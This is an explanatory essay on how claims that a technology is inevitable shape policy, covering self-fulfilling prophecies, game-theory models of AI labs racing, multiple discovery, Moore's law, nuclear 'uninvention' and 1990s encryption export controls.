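# How claims that a technology is inevitable shape security and AI policy

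## What it means to call a technology inevitable

An inevitability claim is a statement that people will build or adopt some technology whatever anyone decides to do about it. Vendors, executives, officials and activists have made such claims about encryption software, cyberwar and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). They usually add advice, such as that customers should buy the technology now, or that legislators need not try to restrain it, because it is coming anyway. Scholars have long argued over the view behind these claims, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society adjusts to it.

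In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace". The facts may have changed in those eight months, or the January sentence may have been a forecast of what companies and governments would choose to do rather than a finding about what they could do. Calling a technology inevitable blurs this difference, among others.

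### Four claims in one word

A person who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of four claims.

An invention claim is a claim that someone will build a given technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes a clear example from 1983, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held that a machine-driven transformation of humanity was certain, even though the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted".

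A spread claim is a claim that once somebody has built a technology, many others will copy or adopt it. For example, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told US senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" during the 2023–2024 hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines.

A pace claim is that the technology will arrive about as fast as people now expect, and that nobody can delay it much. Amodei made one in January when he remarked that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast".

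To make a futility claim is to say that restraint cannot change the outcome, so policy should only adapt to it. The plainest version is about capitalism, which Michael Rothschild regarded as a natural phenomenon. He called being for or against such a thing "a waste of time and mental energy".

The claim that a technology will be built and the claim that it will be built soon need separate evidence, because the first can be true while the second is false. Charles Babbage conceived a calculating machine in the 1820s, but engineers did not complete most of it until 1991. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the workmanship of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. Someone who predicted in 1830 that the machine would be built soon would have been right that it would be built but wrong about the timing by a century and a half.

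The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is the most general form of the invention claim. He suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. Even if this is true, very little follows for policy. The conjecture assumes that the work continues, so nobody can use it to prove that the work must continue. It also gives no date, so it is consistent with a delay of five years or five hundred. Sandberg, who takes the conjecture seriously and is worried by it, argues that the order in which technologies arrive remains open and matters a great deal. For example, nothing obvious stopped people from developing vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and doing so could have spared the New World its great epidemics.

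People can easily move from "someone will build it" to "nothing we do will help", even though the second does not follow from the first. Bostrom sets out this reasoning in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), which the Effective Altruism Forum post *differential technological development* reproduces. The argument is that the more power a technology offers, the more certain it is that somebody, somewhere, will pursue it, and so "Funding cuts will not stop progress". But Bostrom advised delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which makes sense only if effort can change when technologies arrive.

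Stated carefully, the futility claim is a comparison. Take an outcome and a date, say "somebody has built the system by 2035". Restraint is futile if the outcome is about equally likely with restraint and without it:

P(outcome | restraint) ≈ P(outcome | no restraint)

A confident forecast that a technology will be built does not show how much restraint would change the odds. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 95 percent chance of existing by 2035 if nobody holds back and a 40 percent chance if governments seriously try to restrain it, but gives such an attempt only a 5 percent chance of happening. The overall forecast is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 92 percent, which is high because the forecaster doubts that governments will try. A legislator who hears "92 percent" may conclude that there is no point in acting, even though the forecaster thinks a serious attempt would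 cut the probability by more than half.

Predictions that people won't choose restraint are sometimes confused with claims about what restraint would achieve. At one of the hearings covered in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." That may have been good political judgment, but he was forecasting a choice on which he had a vote, and his forecast wasn't evidence of what a pause would achieve.

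The time a technology takes to arrive can vary widely even when the end point is the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going through an AI "takeoff", a period of very rapid gains in capability. They take 18 months when racing and 69 months under a common rule on how much of their effort goes into research. The model is illustrative, and its figures are not a forecast. The laboratories get through the takeoff in both cases, so an invention claim would be true in both. A pace claim based on the racing case would be wrong by a factor of nearly four under the common rule.

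### Merton's bank

A forecast about people, unlike one about a comet, can change what it describes. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors come to withdraw their money, and others see the line and join it. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the false rumor becomes true.

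Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behavior, which makes the false idea come true. He called the result a "reign of error". People who spread a false rumor that a bank is failing, for example, can point to the ruined bank as proof that they were right. In an example closer to security policy, two governments believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" preparations with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that the prediction fails. An alarming forecast about a technology could help bring about what it predicts or help prevent it.

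Merton also thought that self-fulfilling prophecies could be stopped, and by institutions more than by argument. In the 1920s an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations, and in the years around the crash of 1929 the average was 2,276. In the twelve years after Congress created federal deposit insurance, it was 28. Depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it, whatever they hear. Merton concluded that a self-fulfilling prophecy works only in the absence of "deliberate institutional controls".

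Historical evidence supports Merton's bank-run example less than its fame suggests. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the statistical work on American bank runs and found good evidence that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but little evidence that runs often destroyed them. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his parable, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. State insurance schemes in the 1920s seem to have halved the suspensions that runs caused, but runs caused only a small share of all suspensions. Much of the fall from 2,276 to 28 therefore probably had other causes. A story about a belief making itself true can be coherent and memorable but mostly wrong about the case it describes, which is a reason for caution with similar stories about technology.

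Biggs also narrowed the definition with two conditions. A belief is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and if at least some of the people involved mistake the belief for a simple response to the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they all understand this, so Biggs does not count it as self-fulfilling. An executive fits the definition if they race because they expect rivals to race and later insist that the race was always going to happen.

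Biggs gives several reasons why people form the false belief in the first place, and all of them have counterparts in technology. Those who hold the belief may have power or recognized expertise, so others do not challenge it. Wrongly rejecting the belief may also be much worse than wrongly accepting it. A depositor who withdraws needlessly loses an afternoon, while one who wrongly leaves money in the bank loses everything. Someone may gain by spreading the belief, as the seller of a remedy does, or may spread it out of conviction. Biggs caricatures the logic of the committed Marxist as "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!"

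### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories are working on the same powerful and risky system. Each laboratory's director must choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the others' choices. A director who holds back gets 4 points if all five hold back and 0 if any of the others races. A director who races gets 2 points whatever the others do.

Let P be the chance, in one director's judgment, that the other four all hold back. Holding back is then worth 4P on average, while racing is worth a certain 2, so the director should hold back only if P is greater than one half. If the director treats the rivals' decisions as independent, P is the product of the chances that each one holds back. A director who puts each chance at 0.9 gets a P of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and holds back. At 0.8, P is about 0.41, and the director races. The tipping point is about 0.84 for each rival. It would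 be 0.5 with a single rival and about 0.93 with nine, so holding back requires more trust in each rival as the number of rivals grows.

If a respected figure announces that everyone is going to race, the announcement can make all five directors race by lowering their trust in each rival from 0.9 to 0.8, even if it doesn't convince them that their rivals are reckless. Each then collects 2 instead of 4. The forecast comes true, but it would have been false if nobody had believed it. An announcement that everyone is ready to hold back can have the opposite effect if it raises trust past the tipping point. An arrangement that ties the rivals' decisions together can also lead directors to hold back. If the other four are going to act as a bloc, and the director trusts the bloc at 0.8, then P is 0.8 instead of 0.41, and holding back is the better choice.

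In a modified version of the game, the payoff for racing while all the others hold back is 5, because the lone racer takes the whole market. Everything else stays the same.

| The director's choice | The other four all hold back | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, original payoffs | 2 | 2 |
| Race, changed payoff | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now worth 5P + 2(1 − P) = 2 + 3P, and holding back is still worth 4P. Racing is therefore worth 2 − P more, which is always at least 1, so a director should race whatever she expects the others to do. The five would still be better off holding back together, at 4 each, than racing together, at 2 each. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, whereas the game with the original payoffs is a coordination game, or trust game.

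In the prisoner's dilemma, the forecast that everyone will race also comes true, but it would do so whatever the directors believed, so reassuring speeches would not help. Changing the payoffs would help, which in practice means enforcement, and the amount matters. If any laboratory that races is fined, a fine below 1 does not change the outcome. A fine of 1.5 turns the situation back into a trust game with the old tipping point of one half, so forecasts matter again. With a fine above 2, holding back is the best choice whatever a director expects of the others. Enforcement may therefore be strong enough to make restraint possible but too weak to stop a rumor of racing from undoing it.

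In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule and does not slow the race, since each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. But the model's five directors make a single choice and never meet again, while real companies adjust to one another over years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm that gets ahead of safety research exposes both to disaster. The prospect that a rival will speed up in response can then sustain restraint without an outside enforcer. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone. When the risk is high, steady pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and a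 forecast could affect which one occurs. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

People disagree about which game AI companies and their governments are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider two states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They argue that advocates of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and unilateral restraint 0. The paper lowers the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain the domination it hopes for. It concludes that racing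 is then no longer the dominant strategy. That conclusion barely holds on those numbers, because a state certain of its rival's restraint does equally well either way, and a state with any doubt still does better by racing. In a trust game, each state prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back. For that to be true here, the value of racing alone has to fall below 3, which it would if a lone racer also ran a serious risk of catastrophe.

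*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether states are bound to race depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be relative to the prize. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When two states are nearly level and fear each other's lead more than losing control of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome. If they think a catastrophe would be worse, they may fall in a region the paper calls "Trust", where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable and each state mainly needs to believe that the other will pause too. If they think it would be worse still, each state pauses whatever the other does.

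The word "perceived" matters because a mistaken belief about the prize can start a race just as surely as mistrust can. Directors who wrongly think that the lone racer wins 5 will race even if the true figure is 2. Similarly, Fisher and Severini say the conviction that AGI will transform society creates pressure to reach it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races can persuade its opponent that racing is necessary, making the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

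### Three tests

A prediction that comes true may have been a sound forecast, a sales argument that happened to be right, or a self-fulfilling prophecy. The outcome alone doesn't show which it was, since all five laboratories end up racing in both games. Three questions help tell them apart.

The case for an inevitability claim rests on the evidence the claimant offered at the time. The later outcome can't settle whether the claim was right, because the claim may have helped cause it, as in Merton's example of a rumor that ruins a bank. The evidence also has to fit the claim. A working prototype supports a claim about invention, and copies in ten countries support a claim about spread. A claim that restraint is futile needs a comparison between places or periods with and without restraint, which claimants seldom provide.

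Whether a claim of inevitability shaped a decision depends on whether the decision-makers gave it as a reason and whether their other reasons would have been enough without it. Biggs raises the second question about Merton's main example. Merton held that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they believed Black children were less intelligent, and that the poor schooling then produced poor results. Biggs suspects that the belief mostly rationalized hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have increased the schools' funding. An official who calls a technology unstoppable may likewise have wanted to buy it, or to avoid regulating it, for reasons of money or party. Speeches and votes show whether people used the claim, but it is harder to establish whether they would have decided differently without it. The best sign is often what the same people did when the claim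 conflicted with their other reasons.

Researchers can't rerun history to see whether an outcome would have differed if people had disbelieved the claim that it was inevitable, but they can occasionally come close. Biggs describes an experiment in which a music website's operators secretly inverted the popularity rankings, so that users saw the least downloaded songs listed as the favorites. The worst songs gained downloads and the best lost them, although over time the very best climbed back. For a technology, the nearest equivalent is a country, company or profession that did not accept the forecast and acted accordingly. Such comparisons are rough because the doubters usually differ from the believers in other ways too. The answer may also vary by claim, as it did by song. Disbelief might delay a technology by twenty years, which would refute the claim about its pace but not the claim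 that it would eventually be invented.

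## Do inventions have to happen? Scholars' answers, 1922 to 1998

The best evidence for the claim that an invention had to happen is multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in a paper called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours. The writer Brian Potter, in an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, mentions later cases, including the integrated circuit (Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, 1959) and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s.

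Ogburn argued that inventors mostly recombine what already exists. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was likely to put an engine in a boat, and the 1922 list names five claimants to the steamboat. Need alone is not enough. Parents in earlier centuries wanted to keep their babies alive as much as modern parents do, but they lacked the medical knowledge. On this view, if an inventor dies young, someone else with the same materials will make the invention a little later.

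Merton took the argument further. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He noted that the idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte and Engels had all come upon it.

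Merton's condition about attention matters for policy because funding and permission determine what researchers work on. He thought discoveries were inevitable only if people were looking for them. He also thought that one scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so losing the genius would slow a field down even if it prevented no discoveries.

The 1922 list is weaker evidence about technology than its title suggests. Only 13 of the 148 entries are in its group of practical mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter, though a few others, like the telephone, are listed under electricity. Most are findings in mathematics and the sciences. Neptune already existed when Adams and Leverrier found it, but somebody had to design, finance and sell the typewriter. Some entries also group work done many years apart, so they don't support claims about pace.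 Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Archimedes shares an entry on hydrostatics with the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, who came more than 1,800 years later.

A list of inventions also leaves out the ones that nobody made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with a model in which a thousand blindfolded men reach into a tree that holds a thousand apples, and each grabs one at random. On average, 368 apples end up with one hand on them, 184 with two, 61 with three and 19 with four or more. So more than one man grabs 264 of the 632 apples that anyone reaches, or about 42 percent, and these are the equivalent of multiple discoveries. The other 368 apples stay on the tree. Real researchers don't choose at random, and they crowd toward the problems that are most ready to be solved, but multiple discoveries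 could still be very common in a world that missed a great many inventions.

Ogburn saw little significance in inventions that people had made only once, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something that is already widely known. That is fair, but it also means hardly any case could count against his thesis. The wheel was difficult for him to explain because he thought people had probably invented it only once. He could only suppose that other places had lacked some condition that nobody had yet identified.

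### Hand-mills and steam-mills

Another argument for inevitability is that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner examined how much of this he could defend. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he argued that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so no society could reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity.

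Heilbroner cited as evidence multiple discovery and the absence of technological leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example, or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He added that many scientists would be willing to predict technical capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. This is his weakest point, because being willing to make predictions doesn't make them accurate, and Heilbroner himself cited a catalogue of embarrassing ones.

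His argument about constraints is stronger. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had a workable idea for a steam engine but struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. An engine industry could not develop without a metalworking industry, which in turn needed capital and specialized trades. Hero of Alexandria had described a small steam device in antiquity, but it remained a toy. These constraints limit pioneers more than later adopters, though. Many countries adopted mobile phones without ever running landlines to most homes.

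Heilbroner conceded that a technology's success depends partly on social conditions. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither country because they lacked government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them, labor was expensive and there was no guild tradition. He settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". He also thought that technology seems to run by itself only in a particular period of history, when markets have unleashed technical change and the means of controlling it are still "rudimentary". He concluded that the problem would last until people had built far more public control over technology than existed in 1967, so he was not claiming that efforts to control it are futile.

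Multiples and sequences together support a modest invention claim. When the parts are available and several capable people are looking, somebody will probably succeed, often within a few years. How many copies people then make, what they use them for, and which design they choose all remain open. Heilbroner quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying, so someone sure in 1850 that humans would fly had no good reason to expect airplanes rather than airships.

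### Early choices and late ones

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why technology so often feels unstoppable. He traced that feeling through modern political thought and took it seriously, but he attributed it to human conduct. People build large systems and then adjust their own aims to suit them, a habit he called "reverse adaptation". An electricity company that has built too many power stations, for example, starts persuading its customers to use more power. In a 1980 essay, Winner argued that people have the most room to choose when they first introduce a technology, because their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit.

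This is good advice if people know at the start what to choose, but usually they don't. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology*, also published in 1980. Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early years of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes had become bigger worries, people had built towns around the car.

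Some people treat the Collingridge dilemma as a reason for resignation, and an industry can exploit it by telling legislators for ten years that it is too early to regulate, and then that it is too late. Collingridge instead concluded that, because early forecasts are unreliable, decision-makers should favor technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and should avoid depending heavily on any single one. His dilemma concerns the difficulty and expense of control, which may be a good reason to leave a technology alone but do not show that control is futile.

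The American historian Thomas Hughes argued that a technological system is open to influence from society when young, but influences society more as it matures. He called this "technological momentum". It builds up as companies invest in a system, engineers build their careers on it, and customers and regulators adapt to it. Hughes restated this view in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection that also reprinted Heilbroner's article.

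One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. The war left it with huge plants and a staff expert in this kind of chemistry, so it looked for other uses for them. It made wood alcohol and then turned to making gasoline from coal. This gasoline could not compete with cheap oil, and in December 1933 IG Farben, the combine BASF had joined, got the new Nazi government to guarantee a price for it. Synthetic fuel was going ahead in 1935 because a government had agreed to pay, though an observer at the time might have called it unstoppable.

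The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a persistent pattern of technical change does have momentum, but "never momentum of its own".

### How a forecast becomes a schedule

MacKenzie argued that trends such as the steady rise in computing speed persist partly because engineers and investors believe they will. Some economists of the time called such trends the "natural trajectories" of technology.

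MacKenzie took an example from missile guidance, whose history he had written in *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990). Some people did not want missiles to become more accurate, because a missile that can destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground makes it tempting to strike first. But many of them assumed that accuracy would keep improving regardless of arms-control treaties, so they felt unable to oppose the trend. MacKenzie counts their failure to oppose it as one of the things that made it possible.

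There is some reason to think that greater missile accuracy was optional. Airlines bought navigation systems that worked on the same principles as missile guidance, but once these were good enough to get a plane across an ocean, the airlines cared more about reliability and cost. It is much harder to know whether louder opposition would have stopped the missile designers, who had powerful customers.

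The mechanism is easier to see in supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry roughly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he had decided to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. A chip expert led him to expect a fourfold gain from faster components, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

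The forecast also limited designers' ambitions by giving everyone a shared estimate of what was realistic. Few supercomputers cost more than $20 million, and a designer who aimed for a fiftyfold gain would have faced a higher price and a greater risk of failure. If he had not moderated his plans, his managers would have.

Moore's law is a famous example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most advanced chips was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. MacKenzie called the law a belief that had become self-fulfilling because it guided investment and design decisions. He also complained that scholars had published almost nothing on why the pattern held.

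Industry roadmaps made this guidance explicit. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, purer materials and new design software, which come from different companies and must all be ready at about the same time. A supplier that is two years early has no customers, and a late one delays everyone else. In 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association brought chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories together to write a shared plan. They revised it every few years, and in 1998 they opened it to the European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese industries.

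The planners assumed that progress would continue at about the usual rate and worked out what that would require. Their tables gave the size of a chip's features in each generation, up to fifteen years ahead, and what every tool and material would have to do by then. They flagged the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that researchers and funders could work on them. Moore came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to the predicted rate.

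Unlike Merton's depositors, who mistook a rumor for a fact, the chipmakers knew that the trend depended on their own spending. Under Biggs's stricter definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, Moore's law therefore resembles the British habit of driving on the left more than it resembles a bank run. MacKenzie uses the term more broadly, and points out that money also works only because people expect others to keep accepting it. Outsiders were more likely to make the depositors' mistake. One economist whom MacKenzie quotes described Moore's law as "almost a 'natural law'" of the industry.

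Belief alone could not have sustained Moore's law. Physics also mattered, because for decades making components smaller made them cheaper and usually faster. Many people in the 1960s were just as sure that airliners would keep getting faster, and they were wrong. By the mid-1990s an advanced chip plant cost about $1 billion, and MacKenzie thought Moore's law was looking less certain. The industry published its last international roadmap in 2016.

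The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied an earlier stage, when a technology is still mostly promises. Researchers who want money promise what their field will deliver. If a ministry accepts the promise and makes it a program goal, the researchers must then deliver what they had only called possible. Rivals read the program and conclude that they need one too. In 1998 van Lente and Rip described how several separate lines of research in the Netherlands became a single funded field, "membrane technology", in much this way. Their work helped found what is now called the sociology of expectations.

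MacKenzie noticed a similar pressure in factories. Some managers disliked mechanization because it meant change, expense and uncertainty, but a powerful argument for it was that other firms and other countries would mechanize and drive slower firms out of business. This is a commercial version of the race argument. Like the five laboratory directors, each firm may be right about its rivals, and all of them may be moving faster than most would have chosen.

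### Uninventing the bomb

If institutions and expectations keep a technology going, it might disappear when they fall away. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that even nuclear weapons, the usual example of something people cannot uninvent, could be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A group of American defense and international relations scholars had taken the opposite view, writing that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

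Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designing a bomb takes this kind of know-how, two generations without designing or making one might be enough to lose it, even if every document survived. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent them.

Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first bombs. By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea in place, and Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. In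 an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill had proved just as important as a knowledge of nuclear physics.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories' staff had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured explosive power. They relied on judgment they had formed through tests. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons.

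The spread of the bomb supports the same conclusion. The Soviet Union had a description and a detailed diagram of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos. Both countries first tried to copy an American design but ended up doing something closer to reinventing it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raised the main objections to their own argument. Everyone now knows that the bomb works, and this alone would encourage anyone who tried again. Relevant skills would also survive in the nuclear power industry and among experts on conventional explosives. A crude weapon might take much less skill than the ones governments have built. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with the right nuclear material could make one. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis that stressed hands-on experience.

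This last objection has had one partial test. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California chose three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they never had to build anything, and experienced weapons scientists worked out what their proposed experiments would have shown. The exercise therefore shows how far written knowledge can take a designer, but it shows much less about the practical work of building a bomb.

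Later events partly support MacKenzie and Spinardi. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that American weapons makers had lost the ability to produce a material they needed to refurbish an old warhead. They had kept few records of the process, and almost all of the staff who understood it had left. They recovered the skill after a delay of about a year. So this kind of knowledge can be lost within a generation, even in the country that invented the bomb, but a rich state that wants it back can probably get it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the loss of know-how to friction. It would slow a rearming state down, perhaps enough for others to notice before it finished.

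People also abandon technologies that they remember. Teller once wanted to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs, and the physicist Freeman Dyson spent years on a rocket powered by nuclear explosions. Both ideas are still documented, but nobody builds either. An essay on the website Common Dreams says, "Crappy ideas don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned." But governments with nuclear weapons do not regard them as a bad idea. Ritchie (2023) combines the two approaches in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system, in which skills erode, institutions close and people come to see the weapons differently.

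## Encryption and the claim that it could not be contained, 1988 to 2000

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is strong if even a government with many computers has no realistic chance of finding that key. Governments wanted to limit strong encryption because it would keep their intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages and their police from listening to suspects' phone calls.

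Encryption was much harder to restrain than the atomic bomb because using it requires neither uranium nor a staff of 3,000. In the 1970s the US government itself had published a good method, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which any competent programmer could build into a product.

A key is a string of bits, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. DES keys had 56 bits. American law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a license to export them. From 1992, mass-market software qualified for easier export approval only if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which made them 65,536 times quicker to search than DES keys. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get stronger encryption.

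### "Essentially unstoppable"

Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, circulated *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988. He predicted that within ten years faster computers would make anonymous, untraceable dealings between strangers "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable", and that encryption would completely change governments' ability to tax and regulate. He expected governments to resist and granted that many of their worries would be valid, since criminals would use the networks and there might even be markets for assassination. He thought the networks would spread anyway.

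May borrowed his opening, about a specter haunting the world, from the *Communist Manifesto*. He also shared the attitude of the committed Marxist whom Biggs caricatured, who works to bring about a revolution he considers inevitable. In 1992 he helped found the Cypherpunks, a mailing list whose members wrote and distributed encryption software. His later essay *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* includes the line "Technology has let the genie out of the bottle", though programmers were responsible for much of encryption's spread.

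Philip Zimmermann released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He hurried its release because a Senate bill seemed likely to require communications companies to give the government readable copies of messages, so the threat of restriction sped up PGP's spread. The program quickly reached the internet, and federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported it. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

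Software companies took a more respectable version of the argument to a House subcommittee in October 1993. According to *Notes from House Hearing on Cryptography Export Controls* (1993), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the chairman, Sam Gejdenson, accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of trying "to control the uncontrollable" and put the genie back in the bottle, an image senators would later hear applied to AI. One witness used a laptop and a modem to download a copy of DES from a computer in Germany while the members watched. The NSA responded in a secret session.

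Stephen Walker testified at the same hearing for the Software Publishers Association (Walker 1993, *Oral Testimony*). He had spent 22 years at the Defense Department, including time at the NSA, and now ran a security company. He said he had tried to sell the British government an email program but could export only a 40-bit version, which the British declined because they could already get DES in Britain. Walker then hired British scientists to rewrite the program from published specifications. He estimated that his company had lost about $2.5 million in sales over several years, and he asked Congress to weigh such losses against "the inevitable reduction of our interception capabilities".

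### The government's case for delay

Critics often oversimplified the government's position. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) drew on consultations with senior officials and concluded that export controls had two main purposes, "to delay the spread" of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would shrink in the long run. The government and its critics thus both expected strong encryption to spread, but they disagreed about whether slowing it was possible and worthwhile.

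Delay has value even if containment eventually fails. An intelligence agency that can read unencrypted traffic for another five years gains intelligence during that time and has longer to develop other methods. Whether the delay justifies the controls depends on how long it lasts and how the controls affect everyone else's security, and neither can be determined from a forecast that containment will eventually fail.

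Police worried about encryption inside the United States, which export controls did not directly restrict. In response, the administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, an encryption chip for telephones that the NSA had designed. It used 80-bit keys and was much stronger than DES, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of the key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls. Using Clipper was voluntary, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

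In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around Clipper's key escrow. A Clipper device sent a block of data with each call that identified the chip to investigators, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The two parties would then have a strongly encrypted call that investigators could not decrypt. The wait made this impractical for ordinary phone calls, but the flaw still embarrassed the program.

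A more basic problem for Clipper was that companies had little use for a spare key to their phone calls, which would explain why few people bought Clipper phones. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee loses the original or leaves on bad terms, but it rarely needs to recover a past call. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, acknowledged this difference when he defended key recovery, Clipper's successor, in which private companies could hold the spare keys. In *Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, Freeh (1997) told senators that police, not corporations, needed quick access to communications in transit, and he concluded that Congress could not leave the matter to the market.

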